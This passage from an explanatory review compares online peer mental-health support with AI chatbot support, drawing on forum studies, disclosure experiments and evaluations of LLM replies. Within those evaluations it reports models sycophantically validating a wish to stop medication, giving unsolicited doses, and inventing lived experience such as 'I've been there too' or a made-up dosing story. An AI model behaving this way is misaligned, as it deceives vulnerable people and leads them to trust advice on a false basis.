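| Everyone | 70 of 400 (17.5%) | 138 of 400 (34.5%) |

Among people with similar distress, the risk is only 2 percentage points lower for those who received the comment. The overall difference is 17 points, but most of the people who received the comment were less distressed to begin with.

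In *The Language of Social Support in Social Media* (2017), Munmun De Choudhury and Emre Kıcıman studied whether people who had posted in Reddit's mental-health communities later posted in r/SuicideWatch. They compared people with similar histories who had and hadn't received comments containing particular words, then sorted the words by type of support. Esteem support (confidence in the person) and network support (a sense that others understand) were more prominent than other types among the words associated with a lower risk of a later r/SuicideWatch post.

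Matching gives better evidence than a simple correlation, but it only removes differences that the researchers can measure. The data can't confirm the assumption that no other differences affect the result. If two men write similar posts but one has a brother staying with him, their Reddit histories may not show it. The outcome, posting in r/SuicideWatch, is also an imperfect measure of suicidal thinking. Someone who posts there may be asking for help at last, while someone who is getting worse may stop writing.

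### What members gain

Surveys and interviews can cover what posts leave out, such as how members feel and what they get from reading. *Impacts of Using Peer Online Forums in Mental Health* (Lobban, Caton and colleagues, 2025) combined a survey of 791 people and interviews with 52 people with an analysis of posts from two forums. The study involved seven British forums and was a realist evaluation, a method for explaining why a service works for some people in some circumstances and not for others.

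Three-quarters of the respondents had anxiety or depression scores high enough for the National Health Service to class them as clinical cases, compared with 94 per cent of people in its talking therapies in north-west England. Fifty-eight per cent said that using their forum made them feel less alone, while 18 per cent said it did not. Forty-seven per cent said it made them feel less isolated, while 21 per cent said it did not.

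Over 12 weeks, the average score on a 21-point anxiety scale fell by about 0.75 from a starting score of 10.75. The health service's therapy programme treats only a change of 4 points or more as reliable. Depression scores did not change significantly. The study had no comparison group, so even the small fall in anxiety might have happened without the forums. Only 326 of the 791 respondents completed the last survey, and people who had left a forum because it upset them were unlikely to be in the sample.

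Reviews of peer support in general show a similar pattern. According to Lobban and colleagues, the benefits are mainly in personal recovery and less in clinical symptoms. Personal recovery includes confidence in managing one's own mental health and a sense of connection. But those reviews mostly concern face-to-face support.

One of the few randomised trials of an online group found a delayed effect on depression. Kathleen Griffiths and colleagues (2012) assigned Australians with depressive symptoms to a 12-week online support group, an automated self-help programme, both or a control website. The support group had done no better than the control website at 12 weeks, but its members were less depressed than the control group at 6 and 12 months.

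The interviews suggest that forums help partly because members trust advice more when it comes from someone who has been through the same thing, particularly someone of a similar age or in similar circumstances. Some members felt less strange after seeing other people's experiences accepted, even if they posted nothing themselves. Those who posted could get more specific advice and feel more accepted. In the survey, people who had posted were more confident about managing their mental health than those who had only read posts, although confident people may also be more willing to post.

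Some members benefited from writing even when they didn't want an answer. One person used a forum to say that they were bisexual, which they had not told anyone offline, and wrote that it felt good just to say it. Another interviewee suggested letting people turn comments off, because sympathy from others can get in the way. Lobban and colleagues recommend that forums consider a diary-like space where nobody expects a reply. People who just want to be heard might also turn to a chatbot, although it would reply to every message.

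Members also benefited from helping others. Eighty-eight per cent of respondents replied to others at least some of the time. One interviewee had given up on certain coping techniques after a single attempt, but went back to them after recommending them to someone else. Another said that helping made them feel "less useless" and gave them a reason to be here. Being thanked and seeing someone recover made such feelings stronger. These are members' own accounts, so they can't show how much helping improves health.

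### Harms in human communities

People who don't confide in an AI might turn to a forum instead, so the risks of AI need to be compared with those of forums. One risk is getting no reply. An interviewee told Lobban and colleagues that someone who already feels worthless may take a day's silence as proof that they are. On r/COVID19_support, only 71 of the 2,399 posts (3 per cent) received no comment, but Lee and colleagues classed only about a third of the comments there as supportive, so people may get replies without getting support. Smaller forums may have nobody with the right experience, and their regulars can form cliques that newcomers find hard to join.

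Moderation can hurt people too. When one interviewee was younger, they posted about their sexuality and identity, and moderators quickly removed the posts. The interviewee concluded that they shouldn't talk about these things in person either. The moderators may have been trying to protect other members, but someone who has just taken the risk of sharing something personal can easily take its removal as a rejection, especially if nobody explains the reason.

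Reading other people's posts can also be distressing. Shared experience makes a peer believable, but some interviewees found that stories close to their own brought back traumatic memories, and they wanted warnings on such posts. Bad advice is another concern. One interviewee wanted more professional involvement so that members weren't relying on a stranger who recommends magic mushrooms for depression.

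A community's norms can be harmful. Lobban and colleagues cite earlier research that linked some online communities and websites to more suicidal thoughts, lower mood or worse body image. One of those studies was a meta-analysis of websites that promote eating disorders. On such sites, a member may feel understood and accepted by people who encourage the illness.

Researchers know less about how often people get hostile or dismissive replies. De Choudhury and De had no category for them. Lobban and colleagues chose posts that contained "thank you for", which favours good experiences, and they surveyed current members, so they would have missed anyone driven away by a reply like "Grow up and tell her". The 2018 finding on anonymous commenters shows only that anonymity didn't make unsupportive comments more likely in the communities studied, not that such comments were rare.

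Predatory contact is even harder to observe, because it often takes place in private messages. In the best-known case, William Melchert-Dinkel, a nurse in Minnesota, posed online as a suicidal young woman, befriended people in suicide chat rooms and urged them to kill themselves. In 2014 a court convicted him of assisting the suicide of Mark Drybrough, an Englishman who had died in 2005. Such cases appear to be very rare, but they show how someone can exploit the trust that comes from claiming the same experience. Even a kind offer to continue a conversation by private message takes it out of the moderators' sight. One forum member told Lobban and colleagues that they felt able to be more open because nobody could contact them outside the forum.

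The people who help can suffer too. One interviewee would drop what they were doing or rearrange their priorities to answer a post, and called this unhealthy, though better than drinking. Another avoided getting close to anyone because they would worry if that person relapsed and stopped replying. Members felt less responsible when they trusted the moderators to step in.

That shifts much of the burden to the moderators. They have to decide whether to leave a post about self-harm visible for the person who needs an answer or hide it from others it might harm. They also have to judge how long to wait for another member to reply before replying themselves. Lobban and colleagues conclude that moderators need training and support of their own.

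## Short experiments on confiding in AI and being comforted by it

Experiments can test whether people would tell a machine more than they tell a forum, which forum posts can't show. Some measure how much people disclose, and others measure how well the replies comfort them. Most involve a single short conversation.

### Do people tell a machine more?

*It's Only a Computer* (2014), by Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, cites two earlier findings. In a 1973 study, people answered a computer's questions about suicidal thoughts more honestly than those in a traditional assessment. A 1996 meta-analysis by Weisband and Kiesler found that people disclosed more on computer forms, especially about things that were illegal, unethical or stigmatised. Sympathy also encourages people to talk, but a form can't show it.

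Gratch and colleagues therefore tested a machine that could appear sympathetic. SimSensei is an animated woman who asks about sleep and other possible symptoms, nods, and makes remarks such as "I'm sorry to hear that". The researchers recruited 239 adults through Craigslist. They told some that software controlled the character, and others that a person in another room controlled it and could see and hear them. Regardless of what participants were told, software controlled the character in some sessions and a person did in others. This separates the effect of what participants believed about the character from the effect of the interviewer's skill.

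People who believed they were talking to software were less afraid of being judged than those who believed a person was in control, with average scores of 16.5 and 18.6. They also made less effort to create a good impression. Whether a person or software was actually in control made no significant difference to either result. Psychologists often express such differences as Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The paper reports a d of 0.75 for fear of judgment, but its averages and standard errors imply about 0.4.

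The conference paper didn't measure how much people disclosed. Lucas and colleagues published a journal article the same year, apparently on the same experiment. According to Pacific Standard's *I'd Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?*, it found that people were more honest and open when they thought only a computer was listening. However, the comparison was with an unseen stranger listening in, which may be worse than an ordinary conversation. "It was weird, like, I don't even know these people," one participant said. The conference paper's analysis also covers only 154 people, partly because the researchers excluded those who hadn't believed what they were told.

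Annabell Ho, Jeff Hancock and Adam Miner wanted to know whether confiding in a chatbot does people as much good as confiding in a person, as Ho explains in Public Health Post's *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health*. In their 2018 experiment, 98 participants talked about either feelings or facts with a partner they believed to be a chatbot or a person. According to *Replika in the Metaverse*, people benefited equally from both partners, and the psychological benefits came from disclosing feelings.

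Finding no difference in a small study is weak evidence that none exists. With about 49 people for each type of partner, the experiment had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.57 standard deviations and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one, so it could easily have missed a modest advantage for either partner.

A more recent experiment found that people disclosed more to a chatbot they were told was human. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes how Gabriella Warren-Smith and colleagues had 22 people talk to two identical chatbots, one introduced as "Chatbot D12" and the other as a human research assistant called Sam. Participants wrote longer answers to Sam and felt they had disclosed more, although most suspected that both were chatbots. But their answers to D12 expressed stronger emotions.

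Studies of robots have had similarly mixed results. *Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots* cites one study in which people shared more with a human than with a humanoid robot, and another in which people were less tense with a robot, particularly if they were socially anxious.

The topic of conversation may explain some of the disagreement. SimSensei asked about symptoms, which people may fear others will judge. Warren-Smith's chatbots asked about physical health, work, social life and personal goals, topics on which participants probably had less to hide and may have felt that a person deserved a fuller answer. This would fit the 1996 finding that computers have the greatest advantage with stigmatised information. An experiment that varied both the listener and the sensitivity of the topic could test this explanation.

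Word counts are also an imperfect measure of disclosure. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, had people chat by text for five minutes about an emotional experience. Participants wrote an average of 28.7 words per message to an AI and 21.0 to a human stranger. But the AI's messages averaged 57 words and the strangers' 15, so participants may have written more to the AI because its messages were longer.

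The way a chatbot presents itself can also affect how people feel about confiding in it. *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025) compares a chatbot presented as a companion that remembered past chats with one presented as a stranger each time. Participants had one conversation about feelings and one about facts, on different days. If the conversation about feelings came first, they were more comfortable disclosing to the stranger than to the companion. If it came second, that difference disappeared and people enjoyed talking to the companion more. People seem willing to confide in a chatbot that acts like a stranger right away, but to want a less personal conversation first with one that will remember them.

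People may also say more when they speak as somebody else. In *Alter egos alter engagement* (You, Ghosh et al., 2025), 96 students discussed mental wellbeing with an animated AI chatbot. Some spoke as themselves, while others played someone they knew who might benefit from the conversation. Those who played someone else wrote more and expressed their thoughts in greater depth. It is doubtful whether this counts as self-disclosure, though, since a student playing a troubled friend may be revealing the friend's secrets.

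### When the chatbot talks about itself

In Youngme Moon's 2000 experiment, people responded to a computer's trivial disclosures with disclosures of their own. In an example from *Disclosure decisions*, the computer said that it could run at up to 266 MHz but was rarely used to its full potential. It then asked, "What has been your biggest disappointment in life?"

*Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (2026) reports that later studies found conversational AI could draw out disclosures in the same way, but only if the AI's own disclosures seemed relevant and appropriate. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* describes the evidence as mixed and cites a study in which even deep disclosures by a chatbot did not create intimacy.

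*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment with 492 university students in Germany. The experiment tested invented disclosures that sound human, using the Fast Friends Procedure, in which two strangers answer the same questions and read each other's answers. "Deep-talk" questions covered subjects such as the participant's most treasured memory, while "small-talk" questions were less personal.

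Participants thought they were chatting live, but the researchers had collected all the partners' answers beforehand. Some came from real students and the rest from PaLM 2, a Google model that the researchers had prompted to invent six students and answer as each of them.

The researchers measured disclosure by adding up the shares of words about oneself, emotions and social life, using LIWC, the word-counting dictionary that De Choudhury and De used on Reddit posts. In deep talk, the students invented by the AI scored 38.0, compared with 32.3 for real students. Participants who believed they were talking to a human also disclosed slightly more when the answers came from the AI (34.8 compared with 33.3, p = 0.049).

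This is consistent with reciprocity, but the evidence is weak. The p-value is just below the usual 0.05 threshold, and the comparison involves six invented students and six real ones, whose answers may have differed in other ways. The measure is also crude, since "I love my friends" scores highly but reveals little.

The AI also had no treasured memory to share, so participants were responding to an invented one. A truthful chatbot can still describe its limits or how it works, much as Moon's computer did, though this may seem irrelevant to someone in distress.

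### AI comfort in blind ratings

Researchers often compare human and AI comfort using blind ratings. They collect replies to descriptions of difficult situations from people and from a model, then ask raters to judge how empathetic each reply is without knowing who wrote it. Shi and colleagues note that AI replies often get higher ratings, even when the human replies come from doctors or professional supporters. Offering people an incentive to write better replies doesn't narrow the gap. In some of the later studies, the person who described the problem also rated the reply, and AI still did better.

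Shi and colleagues cite a 2025 meta-analysis by Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues in which short empathetic replies from AI were rated higher than those from people, with an effect size of d = 0.55. If the ratings follow bell curves with the same spread, a randomly chosen AI reply would be rated higher than a randomly chosen human reply about 65 per cent of the time.

Blind ratings measure how good the text is, apart from readers' feelings about its author. They don't measure how someone would react to the same text if they knew an AI wrote it, or whether they would feel better a week later. AI may also score well partly because it writes longer replies, and a long reply that mentions every detail of a problem can look attentive.

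Kleinert and colleagues measured closeness instead of the quality of individual replies. Participants rated how close they felt to their partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, where more overlap meant greater closeness. After deep talk with a partner they believed to be human, their ratings averaged 4.48 if the answers came from AI and 3.85 if they came from a real student. After small talk, the real students scored higher, at 4.33 compared with 3.82, but that difference was not statistically significant.

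### The label effect

AI replies can lose their advantage once people know an AI wrote them. According to Kleinert and colleagues, Yin, Jia and Wakslak's 2024 paper *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* found that people preferred AI replies to human ones until they realised an AI had written them, and then preferred the human ones. Shi and colleagues cite several studies in which an AI label lowered satisfaction or perceived empathy, including Rubin and colleagues' 2025 *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*.

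To separate the effect of the label from the effect of the text, researchers need to put both labels on both kinds of text. Kleinert and colleagues did this for deep talk, telling some participants that their partner was an AI when the answers they read came from real students. The averages below are on the closeness scale. Those in the last column are approximate because they are worked out backwards from the paper's overall averages.

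| Who wrote the answers | Participants told "human" | Participants told "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 4.48 | About 3.7 |
| Real students | 3.85 | About 3.7 |

Overall, participants felt less close to a partner they believed to be an AI than to one they believed to be human, with averages of 3.72 and 4.17. They still grew closer to the supposed AI during the conversation, by about one step on the scale. In the table, AI-written answers seem to have an advantage only when labelled as human, as the paper's full title states. This pattern could be due to chance, because the test of whether the label changed the AI's advantage was not statistically significant (p = 0.155).

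The label also affected how much people wrote. Participants who thought their partner was an AI wrote 182 words on average, compared with 198 for those who thought it was human. Kleinert and colleagues suggest that participants in the AI group were less motivated. People who wrote more did feel closer to their partner, but the experiment can't show whether writing less made people feel less close or the reverse.

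For chatbots openly presented as AI, the results from correctly labeled replies matter most. But people who see an AI label in an experiment haven't necessarily chosen to talk to an AI. A 2026 study by Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht let participants choose whether to receive empathy from a human or an AI, and gave everyone their choice. Participants rated the AI's empathy higher, even though they knew its source. Because they chose their own groups, the ratings could reflect differences between the people as well as between the replies.

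### Choosing a human or an AI

Shi and colleagues dealt with this problem by asking people to choose a conversation partner, then assigning one regardless of their choice. Their first three studies recruited 1,951 participants. In Study 1, 250 people recalled an emotional experience from the past month, said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or another participant, and rated both options. Study 2 (851 people) and Study 3 (850) added a five-minute text conversation, using GPT-4o as the AI in Study 2 and Claude Opus 4.6 in Study 3.

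Most people chose the AI: 75.5 per cent in Study 1, 69.6 per cent in Study 2 and 63.2 per cent in Study 3. On average, participants expected a human to be more supportive (d = 0.43) but also more judgmental (d = 0.71). They also expected the AI to be more confidential, which doesn't show that AI chats are confidential. They expected equally good advice from both.

These averages combine two groups with quite different expectations. People who chose the AI thought a human would be only very slightly more supportive but much more judgmental. People who chose a human expected a human to be much more supportive than an AI and no more judgmental.

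Shi and colleagues used logistic regression to see which beliefs mattered most in people's choice of listener. A one-unit increase in how much more supportive someone expected a human to be multiplied the odds of choosing a human by 3.25. The figure was 2.25 for being non-judgmental, 1.40 for advice and 1.36 for confidentiality. Fear of judgment matters, but people also choose a listener they expect to be good at comforting them.

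After people chose, the researchers randomly assigned them to an AI or a human and told them truthfully which they had. The human was another participant, who was given the same instructions as the AI to be supportive and empathetic. The analysis of the conversations covers 944 people who shared an experience and excludes those who listened.

The design is two-by-two, with two possible choices and two possible partners. The table gives each group's size and how much its satisfaction, on a seven-point scale, differed from that of people who chose a human and got one. The satisfaction figures come from the group differences that Shi and colleagues report.

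| | Talked to an AI | Talked to a human |
|---|---|---|
| Chose an AI | 358 people, +1.30 | 258 people, +0.08 |
| Chose a human | 171 people, +0.52 | 157 people, 0 |

One equation describes all four groups:

satisfaction = a + 0.52 × AI + 0.08 × choice + 0.70 × (AI × choice)

Here *a* is the average for people who chose a human and got one, *AI* is 1 for those who talked to an AI and 0 otherwise, and *choice* is 1 for those who chose an AI and 0 otherwise. The AI's advantage is 0.52 points among people who chose a human and 0.52 + 0.70 = 1.22 points among people who chose an AI. The last term is the interaction, the extra advantage the AI had among people who chose it.

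The AI's advantage in satisfaction was therefore smaller among people who had wanted a human, but it didn't disappear. The phrase "only when chosen" in the study's title fits the other three outcomes better. People who chose the AI and got it rated empathy 0.72 points higher than those who chose the AI but got a human, and 0.78 points higher than those who chose a human and got one. They also enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to continue. On these three measures, people who got the AI against their wishes did not rate it significantly higher than people rated human partners.

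The AI doesn't seem to have treated the two groups differently, since another language model judged its replies equally empathetic whether or not people had chosen it. The difference probably comes from the recipients, but that doesn't prove that having a choice improves the experience. Shi and colleagues randomly assigned people's partners but not their preferences, so those who chose the AI may just like talking to AI, and might have liked it as much if nobody had asked them to choose.

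People also changed their minds after the conversation. When asked whom they would talk to next time, 70.1 per cent of those who had talked to an AI chose an AI over a human stranger, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to a human. The assigned partner had a significant effect both on people who had originally chosen the AI and on those who had chosen a human.

Among people who talked to an AI for five minutes, the proportion who chose an AI rose by only 2.4 percentage points, from 67.7 per cent beforehand. Among those who talked to a human, it fell from 62.2 to 45.5 per cent. Most of the gap between the two groups afterwards came from people who were more willing to talk to a human after trying it. The before-and-after comparison is rough, because the two questions were worded slightly differently and no group went without a conversation.

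Changes in people's beliefs may help explain this. Those who talked to a human found their partner 1.23 points less judgmental than they had expected, on a seven-point scale. Those who talked to an AI found it 1.07 points more supportive than they had expected, and somewhat less judgmental. Human partners were no more supportive than expected, and people who had chosen a human were disappointed. Someone who confides only in AI to avoid judgment may never learn that a stranger would have judged them less than they feared.

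Conversations between people were also more likely to fail. The researchers left out about 23 per cent of people assigned to a human conversation, including listeners, compared with 11 per cent of those assigned to an AI, because a partner dropped out, the technology failed or one side sent fewer than three messages. Including everyone who had talked to their assigned partner didn't substantially change the results. The failures also reflect a practical advantage of AI, which is less likely to drop out halfway through a conversation.

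### What a few minutes with a stranger leaves out

These studies mostly compared AI with human listeners who were poorly placed to offer support. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, the listeners were untrained, paid participants whom the researchers matched by availability, not experience. The experiments therefore don't show whether an AI would comfort the man behind the library better than an old friend would, or someone who had also hidden a job loss. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that results might differ if the alternative were a friend, partner or therapist.

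The participants also differed from many people who seek support. Kleinert and colleagues excluded anyone with mental health problems or in psychotherapy, and Shi and colleagues' participants could discuss a happy event. By contrast, *Exploring user characteristics, motives, and expectations and the therapeutic alliance* (Schäfer, Krause and Köhler, 2025) surveyed 527 people who had signed up for a mental-health voicebot and found high levels of loneliness in 86 per cent and depression in 59 per cent. Thirty-six per cent said avoiding embarrassment was one of their motives. Experiments with people who have little to be embarrassed about may underestimate how much such users value a machine, and they can't show whether it would be safe for them.

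Ratings taken right after a conversation also don't show whether it helped. Nils and Rimé found that an empathetic listener made people feel better but did not bring about emotional recovery, and the AI in Shi and colleagues' experiments was instructed to be that kind of listener. The participants' preferences for next time were also only intentions.

People's first reactions to a machine may also change over time. Gratch and colleagues cite a study in which patients became more concerned over time with making a good impression on a virtual human, but less so with a text-based system. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* argues that a chatbot can share some defining features of a close relationship without serving the same functions. Shi and colleagues' fourth study followed people for 28 days to see whether their preferences changed. *Talking to a bot might feel good in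 the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a four-week trial in which French adults enjoyed their conversations with chatbots but ended the month lonelier than the control group.

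## Comparisons of AI replies with replies from peers

To compare AI with people who know a problem first-hand, researchers have a model answer posts from a support community. They then compare its answers with members' replies or check them against the community's norms. The posts describe real problems, and nobody in distress has to read an untested reply. But because the people who wrote the posts don't see the model's answers, these studies can't show how they would have reacted.

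They also produce more text than people can read, so software does much of the scoring. Some researchers count words with a dictionary such as LIWC. Others use another LLM as a judge, giving it a definition and having it label each reply. They then label a small sample by hand to measure the judge's precision (the share of its "yes" labels that are right) and its recall (the share of true cases that it finds). Together these give a rough correction:

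actual rate = rate according to the judge × precision / recall

Suppose a judge labels 30 per cent of replies as claiming personal experience. If its precision is 0.7 and its recall is 0.9, the actual rate is about 23 per cent.

### Replies to suicidal posts

*Suicidal Ideation in Online Spaces* (Shimgekar, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that 19.5 per cent of posts in r/SuicideWatch between May 2023 and February 2024 got no comments, so for the people who wrote them, the alternative to an AI reply was no reply. The researchers had GPT-4o answer each of 2,000 posts from the subreddit under three prompts. The first contained only the post. The second added the type of suicide risk that the post expressed, according to a psychological theory. The third also described a supportive reply, for example as empathetic and hopeful.

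Members' replies to these posts averaged 55 words. GPT-4o's averaged 235 with the simplest prompt and 324 with the most detailed one, which is a lot to read for someone in crisis. Its replies were also more formal and harder to read, at about a US seventh-grade level, while members' replies were at about a second-grade level. GPT-4o's replies were much more alike, scoring about 0.16 on a measure of how much replies differ from one another, compared with 0.46 for members' replies.

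Empathy scores were almost equal, at 0.70 for members and between 0.65 and 0.70 for GPT-4o. But the scoring software was trained on people's reactions to news stories, so its scores may not reflect what a suicidal person finds empathetic.

Two psychologists on the research team reviewed GPT-4o's replies to 200 of the posts. They found none that were overtly harmful or encouraged suicidal thinking, but many were generic. When people wrote that therapy had failed them, GPT-4o often recommended therapy anyway. With the simplest prompt, it sometimes kept the conversation going without suggesting professional help, even when the post mentioned an earlier suicide attempt.

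The psychologists knew that an AI had written the replies. They didn't review members' replies in the same way, although these can be harmful too. Shimgekar and colleagues found that comments on the highest-risk posts were often pessimistic, and one commenter wrote that life is not worth it.

### Whether AI gives the advice that peers give

In *Aligning with Lived Experience*, Chandra, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared the content of the advice. They used 4,455 posts from 2011 to 2021 on mental-health subreddits, each with at least three comments. GPT-4.1 merged the comments on each post into a single answer. Another model split these answers and the tested models' replies into separate recommendations. A recommendation counted as a match if its meaning was close enough to one that members had given on similar posts.

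The researchers tested three small models. Before extra training, the models' recommendations matched members' advice 30, 32 and 46 per cent of the time. After training on the merged answers, all three scored between 47 and 50 per cent. The score measures only resemblance to members' advice, so an unmatched recommendation isn't necessarily bad.

As a side effect, the training led the models to recommend more practical problem-solving and fewer ways of easing distress, although GPT-4.1 had labelled about 70 per cent of the test posts as concerned with easing distress and only 35 per cent with solving a practical problem. Training on members' replies could also teach a model to write as if it had members' experience, which this score wouldn't detect.

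AI can also differ from peers in vocabulary. In *Large Language Models in Peer-Run Community Behavioral Health Services* (2026), peer specialists noticed that models tend to write "patient" and "compliance" where the specialists would say "service user" and "choice". One objected that "we are not clinicians".

### Following a community's norms

In *Follow the Rules (or Not)*, Mittal and colleagues had GPT-4 answer 17,341 posts from five subreddits about recovery from opioid use. The posts predate ChatGPT, so the people who wrote them were asking other people for help. The researchers gave GPT-4 each subreddit's name and description, but not its rules, and asked for a reply that somebody could offer there.

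To add unwritten norms to the written rules, the researchers compared the comments with the most and fewest net votes on ten posts from each subreddit, noting what might explain the difference. They also searched the research literature, narrowing 894 articles to 61. They then used Llama-3, a model from Meta, to judge whether each reply followed each norm. The table gives some of the results.

| Norm | Replies that followed it |
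|---|---|
| Respect anonymity | 94.37% |
| Avoid overwhelming people with information | 85.24% |
| Reflect the person's thoughts and feelings | 80.77% |
| Validate and normalise | 75.03% |
| Avoid prescriptive guidance, such as doses | 65.01% |
| Offer hope | 60.27% |
| Match the support to what the person needs | 60.01% |
| Share lived experience | 30.02% |
| Cite sources | 5.14% |

The replies gave prescriptive guidance in 34.99 per cent of cases, including specific doses and schedules for tapering off medication. They missed what the person needed in 39.99 per cent of cases, and some replies had both problems. One poster asked how to recover without medication, and GPT-4 listed medications. Another wrote about being tired all the time and got an explanation of withdrawal symptoms.

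These rates are approximate. When the researchers checked 50 replies for each norm, the judges' precision and recall ranged from 0.70 to 0.96. One judge misclassified as prescriptive guidance a reply that only repeated the poster's own dose, which makes GPT-4 look more prescriptive than it was. Another counted "I completely understand your frustration" as a claim of lived experience, which inflates the 30.02 per cent rate for that norm.

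The study also has no figures for members' own replies, so its results don't show that GPT-4 was worse than a typical member. Members may seldom cite sources either, and some must recommend doses, since the subreddits have rules against it. The results also don't apply to current models, because the version tested, gpt-4-0613, dates from June 2023 and is now several generations old. The list of norms will probably stay useful longer than the percentages.

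### When following a norm does harm

Three of the researchers, who had clinical expertise in substance use, also read a sample of the replies for possible harms. They found that GPT-4 could do harm by following a community's norms as well as by breaking them. Communities expect members to validate each other's feelings, and GPT-4 told someone who wanted to stop taking their medication that this feeling was "completely valid" without mentioning the risks. The community's norms seem to reward this form of sycophancy.

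Other norms caused similar problems. GPT-4 used community slang such as "addicts" and "clean". Members may use these words jokingly about themselves, but they can be stigmatising when software uses them. GPT-4 also avoided giving firm advice, even to some people who seemed to need urgent medical attention. An experienced member may know when to set a norm aside and, for instance, gently ask why someone wants to stop treatment.

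An AI can't honestly follow the norm of sharing lived experience. In one reply, GPT-4 described starting on 2 mg of a medication and finding the dose a bit high, then told the reader to try a lower dose. The invented story made this unsolicited medical advice seem to come from personal experience.

### Stories that peers tell and models invent

Goel, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I have been in similar situations"*, studied how dementia caregivers use their own stories to support each other. They read 1,000 replies, half from r/Alzheimers and half from ALZConnected, and identified seven types of personal narrative.

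| Type of narrative | Replies out of 1,000 | What the peer describes |
|---|---|---|
| Care navigation | 257 | Dealing with doctors, care homes, insurance or legal arrangements |
| Grief and emotional survival | 193 | Mourning someone who is still alive, and carrying on |
| Advice through experience | 182 | What they tried at home and whether it worked |
| Shared experience | 160 | Having been in a similar situation |
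| Normalisation and identity repair | 66 | Feeling guilty or angry too, and no longer seeing it as failure |
| Boundary-setting | 58 | Realising that they couldn't go on alone |
| Warning | 47 | A mistake or danger that others can avoid |

Goel and colleagues also prompted three fairly small models to answer posts from the two communities as a peer would. Words such as "I" and "my" made up 4.2 per cent of members' words but only 0.9 per cent of the models'. Words about the past made up 3.5 per cent of members' words and 1.4 per cent of the models'. The models used "you" and "your" about twice as often as members did.

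A model that talked about itself as much as members do would have to make most of it up, because it has no parent with dementia and no past to describe. Developers therefore should not treat this gap as a defect to fix. GPT-4o-mini used the fewest first-person words, at 0.2 per cent, and generally avoided claiming experience.

The researchers read 637 of the models' replies and found that they usually kept the comforting message of a peer's story but left out the story itself. For example, where a member might describe what she learned to ask when her father moved into a care home, a model would suggest talking to a social worker. GPT-4o-mini tended to write that "many caregivers share these feelings", a general statement that a reader can check.

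Llama, by contrast, sometimes wrote "I've been there too". The researchers also found an intermediate form, "many caregivers have shared with me", which implies that carers have confided in the model but doesn't claim that it has cared for anyone. They prompted the models to sound like peers and don't report how often any of this happened, so the study shows that models can invent experience under such a prompt, but not how common this is in ordinary use.

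### Why a false "I have been there" is more than warmth

Readers can judge for themselves whether "That sounds overwhelming" fits their situation, but "I've been there too" is a factual claim about the writer. It gives readers a reason to trust the advice that follows, and if it is false, they have trusted that advice on a false basis.

The claim can also give people hope. When a stranger tells the man behind the library "I did the same for four months", he learns that at least one person has been through this and is now well enough to help someone else. He can ask how the stranger finally told his family and what happened next. A model could answer the same questions fluently, but he would learn nothing from its answers about how such conversations turn out.

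There is still a good case for AI that sounds like a peer in other ways. Informal language may put people at ease when clinical language would not. A carer who resents her husband may find it easier to admit this to a chatbot than to other carers, who she fears will think her selfish. Goel and colleagues accept that AI can validate and reassure people without experience of its own. They suggest that it tell users where its knowledge of carers comes from, help them find real stories that carers have agreed to share, and direct them to human peers when they need someone who has lived through the same thing.

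People who read a novel know that it is fiction, which weakens any argument that an AI's invented story is as harmless as a novel if it comforts someone. Users of a clearly labelled chatbot might also understand "I've been there" as a figure of speech, though Goel and colleagues didn't ask any carers how they would take it. The deception is most serious when the words appear under a member's name in a community, where readers have good reason to believe them.

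### When patients take AI answers to their peers

People who confide in AI don't always stop talking to peers. *Catch the Patient, Not the AI* (He, 2026) studies House086, China's largest forum for people with lymphoma and their caregivers. It covers 337 threads that mention AI, all dating from after the release of ChatGPT. Of these, 298 date from January 2025 or later, after the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek had become popular.

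Most people who mentioned AI had used it to get information (83.1 per cent), and some had used it to check a doctor's advice or a care decision (22.6 per cent). Sixty-two per cent described a good experience, but 16.9 per cent felt overwhelmed by what the AI had told them. In one thread, a young carer had shown an AI tool a parent's scan report before doctors had confirmed a diagnosis, and the tool replied that survival was unlikely. Other members described their own fear and how they had recovered, and persuaded the carer to wait for the test results.

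Members responded at least partly to what the poster wanted in 81.6 per cent of the threads, but in 73.3 per cent nobody mentioned the AI. This was almost as common (71.1 per cent) when the poster had asked for help weighing conflicting advice, which nearly always included an AI's answer.

Replying without mentioning the AI can be kind, because a frightened person may need company more than a fact-check. Members sometimes settled the medical question without discussing the AI. One poster's doctor had advised against a treatment that an AI recommended, and experienced members explained that the treatment came in two forms, only one of which was risky for people with weak immune systems. But members also made mistakes about AI. One reassured a patient that an AI had misread a lab result, but the uploaded image showed that the result was abnormal.

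Claude, another LLM, coded the threads. One person checked its coding against the originals, but no second person coded the threads independently. The threads also leave out people who were satisfied with an AI's answer and never went back to the forum, so they can't show how far AI has replaced peer support.

### Undisclosed AI participants

In all of these studies, either the researchers wrote the prompts or the members mentioned the AI. Undisclosed AI replies in a community are much harder to count. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, looked for such text in 51 subreddits from 2022 to 2024. Their detector measures how predictable a text's wording is to a language model, compared with slightly altered versions of the same text. The difference is usually larger for AI-written text than for human writing.

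The detector generally flagged a small share of comments as AI-generated, but the share reached 8.46 per cent in r/teenagers in February 2023. It was minimal in r/SuicideWatch and r/mentalhealth. Flagged comments got about as many votes as others, so readers either didn't notice or didn't mind.

The low figure for r/SuicideWatch may understate the amount of AI-generated text there, because La Cava and colleagues analysed only texts of at least 250 tokens, or roughly 190 words, to avoid false alarms. Half the comments that Shimgekar and colleagues collected from r/SuicideWatch had 11 words or fewer. The detector could have caught a typical GPT-4o reply pasted in whole, but not one cut down to a few sentences.

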